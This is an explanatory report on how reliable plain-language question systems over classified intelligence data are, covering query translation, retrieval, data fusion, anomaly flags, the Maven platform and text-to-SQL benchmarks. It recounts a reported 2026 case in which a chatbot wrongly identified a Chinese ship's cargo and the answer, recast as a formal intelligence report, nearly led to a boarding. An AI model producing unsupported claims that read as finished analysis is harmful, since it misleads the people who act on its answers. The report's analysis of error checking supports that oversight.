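# Asking Classified Data Questions in Plain Language: How Reliable the Answers Are and How to Judge Anomaly Flags

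## What these systems do, and a case where one failed

Intelligence agencies and armed forces collect far more material than their analysts can look through. Some now use natural-language interfaces, which let an analyst type a question in ordinary language and get back a paragraph based on stored data. The answer often comes with a flag, an automated marker indicating that a record, event or pattern deserves attention. The software produces the answer through a series of steps, most of which the analyst does not see.

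The stored material comes from several kinds of collection. Signals intelligence consists of intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar pulses. Imagery intelligence consists of pictures and video from satellites, aircraft and drones. Human intelligence is what people such as recruited agents, defectors and diplomatic contacts tell a collector. Open-source intelligence comes from material anyone can obtain, such as news, company registers and commercial ship-tracking data.

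Governments restrict access to much of this data in two ways. Classification levels (confidential, secret and top secret in the United States) rank information by the damage its disclosure would do. Need-to-know rules further limit each file to cleared people whose work requires it. Two analysts with the same clearance can therefore get different answers to the same question, because the software should search only what each may see.

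### From the typed question to the written answer

An analyst might type, "Which cargo ships that left this port in the past month stopped broadcasting their position near the strait, and is anything about them unusual?" Answering this invented question uses every step the system performs.

The first step is query translation, which turns a plain-language question into a formal query that the database can run. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, writes the query from the question and a description of the database, which gives the names of its tables and columns and sometimes a few sample values. The query must give every vague word a fixed meaning. "The past month" may become the last 30 days or the previous calendar month, "near" needs a distance, and "stopped broadcasting" could mean a gap of one hour or twelve. The database returns the rows that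 match the query, even if the query answers a different question from the one the analyst had in mind.

Much of what agencies hold is text rather than tables, so the software also has to find the stored documents or records it needs to write an answer. This step is called retrieval. A common method converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and gives the language model the ten or twenty passages closest to the question. A report with no passage among them has no influence on the answer, however important it is.

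Fusion combines records from different sources into one account of a person, object or event. It depends on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person, ship, place or organisation. A port log may list a ship under its current name, an intercepted call may use an older name, and a satellite image may show a hull with no legible name. Software compares details the records share, such as a registration number, length, position or time, and joins records that match closely enough. If it joins records of two different ships, it attributes one ship's cargo to the other, and the combined record looks better supported than either original.

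The last part of the analyst's question calls for an anomaly detector. An anomaly is something that departs from a stated or learned normal pattern, whether or not it is a threat. A stated pattern is a rule, such as that no ship should stay silent for more than six hours. For a learned pattern, the software uses past data to estimate which routes, speeds and stops are usual for ships of a given kind, then scores each new voyage by how far it departs from them. It flags voyages that score above a threshold someone has chosen. A ship with a broken transmitter can get the same score as one heading to a secret rendezvous.

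A language model then turns the query results, retrieved passages, fused records and flags into prose. The prose may omit a caveat from the original report or name a cargo that appears in no record, and it will still read as fluently as a correct answer. These are silent errors, meaning wrong results that look normal and trigger no error message. The earlier steps produce silent errors too, and the written answer repeats them.

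Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps after the typed question were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right in about 77 per cent of cases (0.95⁵). This figure is only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a later one sometimes corrects an earlier one's error. Still, a good test result for one component does not show that the whole answer is reliable. Products also differ in the order of their steps, and many detectors run continuously, before anyone asks a question.

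### Counting right and wrong flags

Four numbers measure how well a system flags anomalies, and all of them are calculated from one table of counts. In an invented example, software screens 10,000 voyages, 20 of which carry prohibited cargo.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited cargo | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent cargo | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

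The base rate is the share of screened cases that are true cases, meaning they really are what the flag is meant to detect (here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent). Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags (18 of 20, or 90 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of other cases that the system flags (499 of 9,980, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of flags that are right (18 of 517, or about 3.5 per cent).

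A vendor could truthfully say that this system catches nine smugglers in ten and wrongly flags only one innocent ship in twenty. But if an analyst knows nothing about a ship except that the system flagged it, the odds are still about 28 to 1 that the ship is innocent, because the base rate is low. Bayes' rule, the formula that connects the four numbers, gives the precision for any other base rate.

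An accuracy figure alone can be badly misleading here. The system in the table classifies 9,499 of 10,000 voyages correctly, or 95 per cent. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate but find no smugglers.

### What agencies have put into use, and what they have demonstrated

Among deployed systems, Maven Smart System has a relatively full public description. It is the US Defense Department's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting, and it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data-analytics company Palantir is the main software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, press reports, a book by Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

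Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, fed its installation from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Fusion is a large task at this scale because 179 sources form 15,931 possible pairs, and any pair may hold records of the same vehicle or ship under different descriptions.

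Some of Maven's functions are clearly in operational use. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing those labels. A single map-based display replaces several disconnected systems. The platform reportedly had 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and from this CSIS infers roughly 80,000 users a year later.

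Less is publicly known about the language-model tools, which matter most for typed questions. Palantir supplies them through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Its unpublished documentation describes three tools. Maven Threads is for tasks and analyses on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio offers interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic is for building functions on top of language models without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. These accounts establish that the tools exist, but not how often analysts use them, for which questions, or with what success.

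A 2023 Palantir video showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions and receiving information and proposed courses of action. The scenario was hypothetical, and the functions were still planned. In March 2026 the company published further examples, in which users could ask plain-language questions about detections from drone sensors and another firm's AI system. A demonstration shows only that software can do something once, on data its maker chose. CSIS is rightly cautious, writing only that language models "appear to add" natural-language interaction and broader pattern analysis to Maven.

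Claims about Maven's benefits concern speed and staffing, and most come from people with a part in the programme:

- Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.
- Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that one system now does what took eight or nine.
- An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, told Manson that language models speed up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.
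- An assessment of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 could match a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

The last of these is the most concrete, since it names a unit, an exercise series and a point of comparison, but it measures only output per person in exercises. Speed and headcount don't show whether a cell that produces targets a hundred times faster per person makes mistakes at a lower, equal or higher rate than before. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no recall, precision or false positive rate to support this. Performance may not be measured after deployment either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that of ten officials on Pentagon AI projects surveyed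 by Congress's auditors, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use.

In any case, an error rate for one model would be little help in judging its replacement, and the models are changing. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language functions to date. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has taken the conflict to court. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the firms due to deploy technology on the department's classified networks. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which of their models would run inside Maven.

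Elsewhere, the public record consists mainly of intentions. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI co-workers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 9 September, in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, that the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, wants AI to help analysts sift the data it holds, and that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster".

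### The report on a Chinese ship

One reported failure shows the chain at work. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and other outlets have since retold it.

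Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific, had produced intelligence reporting on a ship's manifest, the list of what the ship carried. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about that reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the software combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence from government holdings, and its answer misidentified the material on board.

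The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Readers trust the format because they assume a person has weighed the sources. Here the formatting made a chatbot's mistake look like finished analysis, and nothing in the retellings suggests that recipients could see how the central claim was produced.

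The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They found an analyst had prepared it with AI and the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

Several unknowns limit what anyone can learn from the case. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told the network that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no public information on what checks the report went through before it spread, or on whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong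 interpretation. The retellings also leave open what prompted the late scrutiny. If a routine review before boarding caught the error, a safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late, but if one officer happened to be curious, the outcome owed more to luck.

Which step failed is equally uncertain. Some coverage describes the claim as invented, and the case soon became known as a "hallucination", meaning machine output that no source supports. But "misidentified the material" fits at least two other failures. The software may have linked the ship to records of a different ship or shipment, which would be a fusion error. Or it may have found a real item on the manifest, such as an industrial part, and wrongly classed it as nuclear equipment. These possibilities are inferences, and each calls for a different check. An invented claim calls for a search for any record that supports it, a fusion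 error for a comparison of ship identifiers, and a misclassified item for a specialist's reading of the manifest line. None of the retellings mentions an anomaly detector, and the chatbot's own conclusion served as the flag.

The account rests on unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources said that the military moved towards an interception, while two described the boarding party and the aircraft. Ynetnews attributes those details to all four. The outlets that carried the story all repeat CNN, so their number adds no confirmation. Counting them separately would be circular reporting, in which one original source appears to be several because reports repeat one another. Some details also differ between reports. TechRadar's headline puts nuclear arms on board, whereas the false report referred to components.

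The case shows one way a chatbot's wrong answer can reach an armed operation. It can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the same commands issued that spring or how many were right. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its people have used GenAI.mil, its generative-AI service. With that many users, even a very low error rate would produce some serious mistakes.

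### Official silence and calls for an investigation

The story included no official confirmation or denial. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the news agency AFP's version of the story, published in The Straits Times.

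Within days, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked for an investigation. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, unrestricted access to examine the ship report and a strike in Minab, Iran. In that strike, an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The senators also asked whether other significant failures had gone undisclosed and called for more public disclosure of the findings.

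IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, and their own letter speaks of a "potential" hallucination. The senators accused the administration of putting the spread of AI ahead of its governance. They also set the standard that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", which no analytic process, human or automated, is likely to meet literally. A more workable reading is that someone must check each AI-generated claim before a report is disseminated. CNN's sources said that no single set of standards governs how the government verifies what these tools produce.

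A second letter followed on 29 October. In it, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia requested a closed-door White House briefing by 11 November and cited the ship as a near-miss, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The letter was mainly about the president's own use of chatbots.

News coverage up to 26 November 2026 gave no sign that an inspector general had opened an inquiry into the ship report. The Pentagon's inspector general did announce a large audit that month, but it covers contracts, loans and equity stakes, including AI purchases, according to LB.ua's *Генеральний інспектор Пентагону проведе масштабний аудит оборонних контрактів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The change in control of Congress may matter more. The Democratic Party, whose members wrote these letters, won both chambers on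 3 November and will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas when it takes control in 2027.

### Three grades of evidence

Speed, staffing and user numbers for these systems are public, but the descriptions above include no error rate measured on classified data. Agencies may well have such figures internally. An outsider has to judge reliability from three grades of evidence, and it matters which grade supports a claim.

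Some evidence comes from working analysts using real tools on classified data. It includes the ship report and, if the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises used classified feeds, the Corps's staffing figures. This evidence is the most relevant to the question, but it is also the hardest to check because the data, prompts and logs are secret.

Comparable evidence comes from testing the same step on unclassified data, such as having a language model write queries for a company's database or a detector look for odd behaviour in public ship-tracking records. Researchers can publish the method and others can repeat it. In an early example, Fortune (2024) reported that a Silicon Valley firm collected and analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking under contract, and that the results far exceeded human-only analysis.

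Inference is reasoning from how a step works to how it will probably behave where nobody has published a test. Examples are the earlier point that two analysts with different access can get different answers to the same question, and the possible explanations of the ship error.

The grades describe where a finding comes from, not how strong it is. An analyst can learn more from a careful public test with thousands of cases than from an anonymous account of a single classified case. But the public test cannot show how far its numbers carry over to classified databases. Those databases may have stranger abbreviations and gaps than public ones, and some of the people they describe are trying to deceive the collector. Both would raise error rates, while expert users and well-kept records would lower them. CSIS notes that classified networks severely limit which models are available, so an analyst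 may not have the new model that was tested in public.

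## Checking how the question was translated

Query translation is the first step, so its errors affect every later step. It is also one of the easier steps to check, because a query is short and a person can read it if the software displays it. The published measurements come from unclassified databases, so they apply to classified data only by comparison.

### From a question to a query

Databases that store tables usually accept queries in SQL (Structured Query Language), a formal language for selecting, combining and counting rows. The language model writes SQL from the description of the database and often from worked examples. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes a commercial product built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that supplies five to ten sample questions, with their queries, for each database. The product also proposes relevant tables for the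 user to choose from.

The model next matches words in the question to columns. It has to match "called at" to a column of port arrivals and "ships" to a column that identifies each ship. Misleading column descriptions cause errors at this step, for people as well as software. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found a test database whose notes marked one column as not useful. But the column separated schools from school districts, and five queries written by human experts were wrong because they ignored it.

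Then the model chooses joins and filters. A join links rows from two tables when the rows share a value, such as a ship's radio number. A filter keeps only the rows that meet a condition, such as having a date within a given range.

Finally, the software runs the query. If the database returns an error, some systems send it back to the model, which writes a new version. The product that Ipeirotis and Zheng tested blocks queries that cannot run. Both methods catch misspelled column names and syntax errors, but neither catches a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked.

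### A port query with three silent errors

In an invented example, an analyst asks in November 2026, "Which ships that called at port A went dark near B last month?" The analyst uses "went dark" to mean that a ship sent no position report for at least six hours, and "near" to mean within 50 kilometres. "Last month" means the silence began in October by local time at B, which is four hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A recorded call at port A counts whatever its date.

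The database has two tables. The table `port_calls` lists arrivals, and `position_gaps` lists every interruption of more than 30 minutes in a ship's position reports, with its start in UTC, its length and its distance from B. Both tables identify ships by radio number, and also by registration number where a ship has one. This query counts the ships correctly:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT g.radio_id)
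FROM position_gaps AS g
JOIN port_calls AS p ON p.radio_id = g.radio_id
WHERE p.port = 'A'
  AND g.km_from_b <= 50
  AND g.hours >= 6
  AND g.start_utc >= '2026-09-30 20:00'
  AND g.start_utc <  '2026-10-31 20:00';
```

The JOIN line links a gap to a port call if both have the same radio number. The lines from WHERE onwards are filters, and the two dates are midnight at B, converted to UTC. COUNT(DISTINCT ...) counts each ship once, however many gaps or port calls it has. The correct answer is 24 ships. Each faulty version in the table runs without an error message and returns a believable number.

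| Version | What differs from the correct query | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 24 |
| Wrong time zone | October starts and ends at midnight UTC | 22 |
| Join that drops ships | Links tables by registration number | 15 |
| "Dark" as any gap | No six-hour condition | 61 |
| Faulty join and any gap | Both of the changes above | 26 |

The time-zone error comes from treating UTC times as local ones. The query leaves out three ships whose only long gap began in the first four hours of October at B, and it adds one whose gap began in the first four hours of November. The total falls by only two, but four ships are wrongly included or left out.

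Joining by registration number drops nine ships without warning. Many small vessels have no such number, and in SQL an empty value matches nothing, not even another empty value. Leaving out the six-hour condition adds 37 ships with shorter interruptions, which may have ordinary causes such as poor reception.

Errors can also offset one another, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a query is right. For example, a query that joins by registration number and counts any gap returns 26 ships, close to the correct 24, but only 15 of those 26 belong on the list, and nine that belong there are missing.

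Jin and colleagues found such mistakes in queries written by experts. Four queries lost almost all of the last day in a date range because the end date meant midnight at the start of that day. Another four counted some rows more than once after combining tables. One reversed latitude and longitude, which moved a weather search from the Persian Gulf to northern Ukraine.

### What the accuracy scores count

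Researchers measure query translation with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each paired with a database and a reference query. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as the reference query, however differently the two are written.

BIRD, a benchmark from 2023, has 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases and keeps the untidy values of the original data. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 55.90 per cent with a prompting method called DIN-SQL. The project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96 per cent. These scores depended on written hints that explained special terms. ChatGPT scored 39.30 per cent with the hints and 26.77 per cent without them. A model would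 be working without such hints on a classified database whose documentation does not explain its codes and abbreviations.

The next major test used larger, messier business databases, often with more than 1,000 columns, and some solutions ran to over 100 lines. *Spider 2.0* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of the tasks, while the project's website, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, gives 17.1 per cent. The website also reports that GPT-4o solved 10.1 per cent, against 86.6 per cent on the older and simpler Spider 1.0.

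Scores had risen substantially by 2026. In June, Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04 per cent on BIRD, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9. These are Google's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. They come from a single-model ranking, which Google Cloud says restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and multi-step software. The top score without those restrictions was about 82 per cent. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions on one database platform, the top score at the end of May was 90.31 per cent.

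Scores in the Spider 2.0-Snow ranking also depend heavily on the software around a model. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78 per cent in XLANG Lab's own basic system, 38.39 in one company's product and 61.43 in another's. DIN-SQL, which did well on BIRD in 2023, scored zero here even with the newer GPT-4o. A buyer who knows which language model a product contains therefore still knows little about how well it will translate questions for an unfamiliar database. The highest scores may also be inflated, because XLANG Lab has published all the questions with their expected results and entrants can adjust their software to this test.

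Execution accuracy can also mark a wrong query as right. In one BIRD example about motor racing, the reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". The stored data contained no lap that long, so faulty and correct queries returned the same driver until Jin and colleagues added an 11-minute lap. Correct queries can also be marked wrong, as when seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow required systems to remove quotation marks from the output but didn't tell them to. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) adds that many tasks allow several valid queries with different correct results, although each task originally had only one reference query.

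The biggest problem is that many of the reference answers are wrong. Jin and colleagues used an AI reviewer to find suspicious examples, and human SQL experts then decided each case. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a BIRD subset (52.8 per cent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8 per cent). More than half of the faulty examples in each set involved misunderstanding the data or how the tables were organised. The BIRD errors remained even though annotators had worked independently in pairs and an expert had reviewed their work.

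To measure how the errors affected scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that contained errors, and retested 16 systems. Twelve improved and four got worse. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.4 points. Some answers became wrong because the system had made the same mistake as the annotator and had received credit for it.

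The 2026 scores can't simply be corrected to account for these errors. The retest covered only 100 questions, so a result of 81 per cent is uncertain by about eight points either way, and the BIRD questions behind the published rankings are secret. Spider 2.0's maintainers updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the version used in the audit. Gemini-SQL2's score of 80 per cent could understate its ability if correct queries were marked wrong because the reference queries were faulty, or overstate it if the system has learned the annotators' habits. Either way, the score is not the probability that an analyst's next query will be right.

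### Questions with several meanings, or no answer

Even edited test questions are often ambiguous. Jin and colleagues found that about 15 per cent in each set had more than one reasonable reading or left the form of the output unclear. One asks for a "Doctor's diagnosis" that could come from either of two tables. The port question is also ambiguous, since "last month" could apply to the silence, the port call or both.

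Military questions can also be vague. *An LLM Maturity Model for Reliable and Transparent Text-to-Query* (Yu and Ray, 2024), a software vendor's paper first presented at a Pentagon symposium, includes a sample question for the most capable class of tools. The question is about the "recent maneuvers" of opposing units in an exercise and any "potential threat patterns". "Recent" might mean six hours or a week, and the database is unlikely to have a column for threat patterns.

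A question is unanswerable when the database lacks the facts needed to answer it. If neither port table has a cargo column, no query can find the ships that carried weapons. The model should report that the data is missing, but it may instead use the closest available column, such as ship type, and return a list of freighters as if that answered the question.

The usual benchmarks do not discourage this. Execution accuracy is scored by comparing results, so a system that declines or asks for clarification gets zero, the same as one that guesses wrongly, whereas a guess might match the reference. High scores on BIRD or Spider 2.0 therefore do not show how often a system answers when it should have asked.

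*BIRD-INTERACT*, a newer benchmark, does test clarification. Each of its 600 tasks includes an ambiguous request and a follow-up, and the system can question a simulated user. One version fixes the order of the conversation, and the other lets the model decide when to ask. According to BIRD (2025), the best models solved only about 24 per cent of the tasks in the first version and 18 per cent in the second. Newer models may do considerably better. The totals also combine several kinds of failure, including SQL mistakes after a good clarifying question, so they don't show how often a model picked one meaning without asking.

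### Whether users notice a wrong query

Showing users the query lets them check it for errors, but they often miss them. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 people with SQL skills 12 BIRD questions each. Ten used the GPT-4o product, which showed an editable query beside the question, and ten wrote SQL by hand. The product group spent 31 per cent less time per question, but only 46 per cent of their final answers were right, compared with 64 per cent for the group writing by hand.

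With so few participants, the accuracy gap may be due to chance (p = 0.08). Excluding one participant whose system kept timing out narrows it to 14 points. The kind of error is more informative than the gap. Of the product users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. So did 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote SQL by hand, which shows that silent errors also occur without machine-written SQL.

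When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten product users submitted a query that looked for those letters anywhere in a name. The query also counted people called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. In recordings of participants talking as they worked, positive remarks did not reliably predict a right answer, so a user's sense that a query looks fine is a poor check.

The study can't show what share of the model's mistakes users caught before submitting, because the product did not log the model's first version of each query. The participants also had hints that named the right columns, which an analyst would not have.

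Even people who know a query is wrong often fail to fix it. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), which extends a 2023 study, Ning, Tian and colleagues gave 26 people only faulty queries to fix. Participants repaired about 56 per cent of them, including 73 per cent of the easy queries and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants did better with errors confined to one part of a query than with errors in how tables connect. In the port example, this suggests users would find the missing six-hour condition more easily than the join that drops ships.

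Recent models seem to help people repair queries. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people worked on difficult faulty queries. They completed 32 of 43 tasks with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and 5 of 16 with only a search engine. A task could count as completed even if the result was incorrect, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. Here too, participants knew in advance that something was wrong. An analyst who gets a plausible answer has no such warning and may never think to ask a second model for help.

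How the software explains a query may matter more than whether it explains it at all. Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise a 30-person test of SQLucid, a tool that highlights which words in the question produced which parts of the query and lets users edit them. Its users completed 85 per cent of tasks correctly, compared with 67 per cent for a step-by-step explainer and 56 per cent for a chatbot. SQLucid combines several features, so the test doesn't show which of them helped.

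None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts. A specialist who has followed shipping near B for years might reject an absurd list that a student would accept. But many analysts don't read SQL, so showing them the query does little to help them.

### Four checks

A plain-language restatement of the query shows how the software interpreted vague words. Most participants in Ning and colleagues' study found step-by-step explanations useful for locating errors, though less so for fixing them. If the port query were correct, a good restatement would mention six hours, 50 kilometres and the exact start and end times in UTC. A reader would notice at once if the six-hour condition were missing, and would notice the time-zone error if they remembered which time zone applies. They might not notice the faulty join, since "matched by registration number" sounds harmless to anyone unaware that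 some ships have none. The restatement has to be generated from the query alone, because a model that also sees the original question may just paraphrase the question and hide the error.

The case for the other checks rests on inference from how queries work, because the experiments above did not test them.

Counting rows at each step shows where joins lose or duplicate them. If 400 different ships have called at port A and 170 of them have an empty registration number, a join by that number can't give a complete answer. Counting the empty values directly works better here than comparing totals before and after the join, because most ships drop out legitimately, having had no gap near B. A row total that rises after a join suggests duplicates.

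A known case is a ship that the analyst already knows should be in the answer. If it is missing, something in the query or the data is wrong. But finding a registered ship that went silent for ten hours in mid-October proves little, because it appears in every faulty version in the table above. An unregistered ship would expose the faulty join, and one that went dark just after midnight on 1 October would expose the time-zone error. It also helps to check a ship that should be absent, such as one known to have had only a two-hour gap. If it appears, the query is counting any gap as "dark".

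Asking the same question in different words is the best of the four checks for finding ambiguity. If one wording returns 24 ships and another returns 61, at least one of the queries does not match what the analyst meant, and comparing the queries shows which word caused the difference. Matching results are weaker evidence that the queries are right, because the same model working from the same table descriptions can repeat its mistake. Yu and Ray propose that the most mature tools should produce stable queries for at least 90 per cent of reworded questions, and tools one level lower for at least 60 per cent. These are targets rather than measurements, and even the higher one allows the query to change for one rewording in ten.

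An analyst needs access to the query itself to use restatements and row counts. Yu and Ray's police tool, QueryIQ, shows both the SQL and the intermediate steps. If the software doesn't show these, the analyst can still try known cases and reworded questions, which need only the answers.

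## Checking what was searched and what was left out

Even a perfect query covers only what is in the tables. For written reports, the software relies on retrieval. Retrieval errors are harder to see than errors in a query, which an analyst can read, because the missed passages don't appear in the results.

The published error rates are for unclassified tools, mainly those used for legal and web research. The effects of access limits are inferred from how such systems work. The bombing of a school in Iran involved classified databases, but the public knows of their role only through the press.

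### How a decisive line gets lost

In an invented example, an agency holds a four-page report on a ship called the Orla. On the first page, a source claims that the Orla loaded missile parts at port A. On the last page, the collector adds, "He has since withdrawn this and believes he saw another vessel." An analyst asks what the Orla loaded at port A. A good answer must account for the retraction, but the software can lose that line at any of five stages.

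The system first splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and stores them in an index. The passage with the withdrawal contains "he", "this" and "another vessel", but not the ship's name, the port or the cargo. A careful reader who saw only that passage could not tell what the source had withdrawn. Web research tools lose context in a similar way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked extracts that two such tools had copied from documents against the full text. The full text did not support 3.8 per cent of one tool's extracts and 6.4 per cent of the other's, a failure the paper calls missing context.

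When the analyst asks the question, the software looks for matching passages. Keyword matching looks for shared words, so it is good at finding a rare name or a registration number but misses a report that uses the ship's old name. Matching by meaning can connect "ship" with "vessel", but it can also confuse ideas that only sound alike. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a legal research tool, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked about opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the same tool offered a real case whose plaintiff was called William Luther. The Orla withdrawal would score badly with either method because it shares almost nothing with the question.

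The software then ranks the passages by score. If a dozen later reports repeated the claim about missile parts, they would probably all rank above the withdrawal. A high-ranking passage resembles the question but may be false or out of date.

The next step is the cut-off, which limits how many passages reach the language model. If the limit is ten, a withdrawal ranked fourteenth is left out, and the list of cited sources doesn't show that it exists.

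Finally, the model writes the answer from the passages it received. Even if those passages include the withdrawal, the model may leave it out or attach it to the wrong claim. A higher cut-off would let more evidence through but also give the model more text to misread.

### What "nothing found" can mean

On a classified system, the answer can also depend on whether the software applies the user's access limits before or after it selects the top ten passages. If it removes restricted passages before ranking, all ten places go to passages the user may read. If it removes them after the cut-off, it may discard eight of the ten and base the answer on the remaining two.

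Access limits can mislead a user even if the software works perfectly. Suppose the collector had put the withdrawal in a separate, more restricted report to protect the source. An analyst with access to that report would learn that the claim had been withdrawn, but a colleague without access would still get a fluent, properly cited answer about missile parts.

An empty result is also hard to interpret, because it has at least four possible explanations:

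| Explanation | What has happened | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody collected or recorded the information | Ruling out the other three |
| Not indexed | The document is in a system the tool does not search, arrived after the last update, or is a scan without readable text | A list of the indexed collections and their update dates |
| Not retrieved | The document is in the index, but matching or the cut-off missed it | A keyword search, or the same question in other words |
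| Not permitted | The document exists, but the user may not see it | A colleague with wider access, or the office that owns the collection |

Software can't always show the user why a search returned nothing. For example, a message that three restricted files mention a ship would reveal that someone is interested in the ship. An agency may reasonably prefer to show the same "no results" message in every case, but then the user can't treat it as evidence that nothing exists.

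An answer that combines several documents can also be more sensitive than any of them. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. An army gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness figures and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the army's weak points, which no single document contained.

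Classification by compilation deals with this by giving a set of facts a higher classification than any of them has alone. Software that copies the highest marking among its sources would label Lee's list too low. His company sells security products, and his example doesn't show how often this happens. But the reasoning holds for any tool that combines records. A person who understands the subject has to review the marking before the answer goes to anyone else.

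### Citations that do not support the claim

Many products attach a citation to each claim. Magesh and colleagues tested how far users could rely on such citations in three legal research products. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 questions to the products and to GPT-4, which had no documents to search. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. People with legal expertise scored every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

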